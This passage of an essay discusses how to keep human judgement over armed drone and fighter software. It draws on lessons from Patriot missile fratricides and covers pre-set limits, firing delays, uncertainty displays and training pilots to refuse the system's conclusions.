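One reply to the dilemma is to have people make their judgements earlier. *GURU* proposes that people stop piloting and instead set a mission's aim and limits, deal with exceptions and authorise actions. This can work well beyond visual range, where a pilot has time to pre-authorise an attack on a particular formation within a set area and period. But the Patriot record shows that people can also judge badly in advance. Those who defined an anti-radiation missile so broadly were not under attack at the time. Somebody has to fit the limits to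 the actual enemy and be able to change them if they prove wrong.

In a close fight, a limit on area is nearly useless because friends and enemies are turning within a few kilometres of each other. A pilot could still choose the opponents before the fight begins, but the software would then have to keep track of which aircraft was which. It would be sensible to bar the software from firing at any aircraft whose identity it had lost, even briefly. Some chances to fire would be missed, but this is probably the only way to keep the software to the pilot's chosen opponents through several hard turns.

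Waiting before firing can prevent mistakes. A short delay before firing would probably have saved the Tornado. At long range, an air force could make its drones hold fire for a fixed interval while their software checked for evidence against its own conclusion, unless an enemy missile was already on its way. In ten seconds, two fighters closing at 600 metres a second get 6 kilometres nearer to each other. This is a real disadvantage but often an acceptable one, especially for a drone with no crew to lose. A gun pass lasting 0.8 seconds is too short for such a delay.

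Better displays could help people use those seconds well. Patriot showed its crew a symbol for a missile. A more helpful display would have shown that the track also fitted a friendly jet descending towards a nearby base, and that a missing reply might mean a broken transponder. There is some evidence that display design matters. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that signals people could feel improved their awareness of hazards without adding to their workload, compared with a purely visual display. However, the volunteers rated their own awareness, so they may have felt better informed than they were.

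A display of uncertainty is also only as accurate as the software's estimate, and image-recognition programs can assign high confidence to wrong identifications. Beyond visual range, a pilot has time to compare the estimate with other information. A pilot can't read a list of alternatives during a dogfight, but a vibration could warn that the software had lost track of a friendly aircraft.

The last reply is to train people to refuse. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's conclusions and added similar incidents to their training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that operators moved on before they became expert, and that the same kinds of error still appeared when tests departed from the script. To be able to refuse, pilots need practice on difficult cases and commanders who will not punish them for holding fire and losing a chance to attack.

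An air force could test whether this works by inserting false requests into exercises without warning the pilots. If a pilot catches 29 in a row, the air force can be 95 per cent confident that the pilot would catch at least nine in ten under the same conditions. For long-range combat, the exercise should include several drones, jamming and a full workload. For a close fight, it should test whether the pilot withholds authority before the aircraft meet, since a later refusal would usually come too late. No air force appears to have published a refusal rate for pilots directing armed drones.
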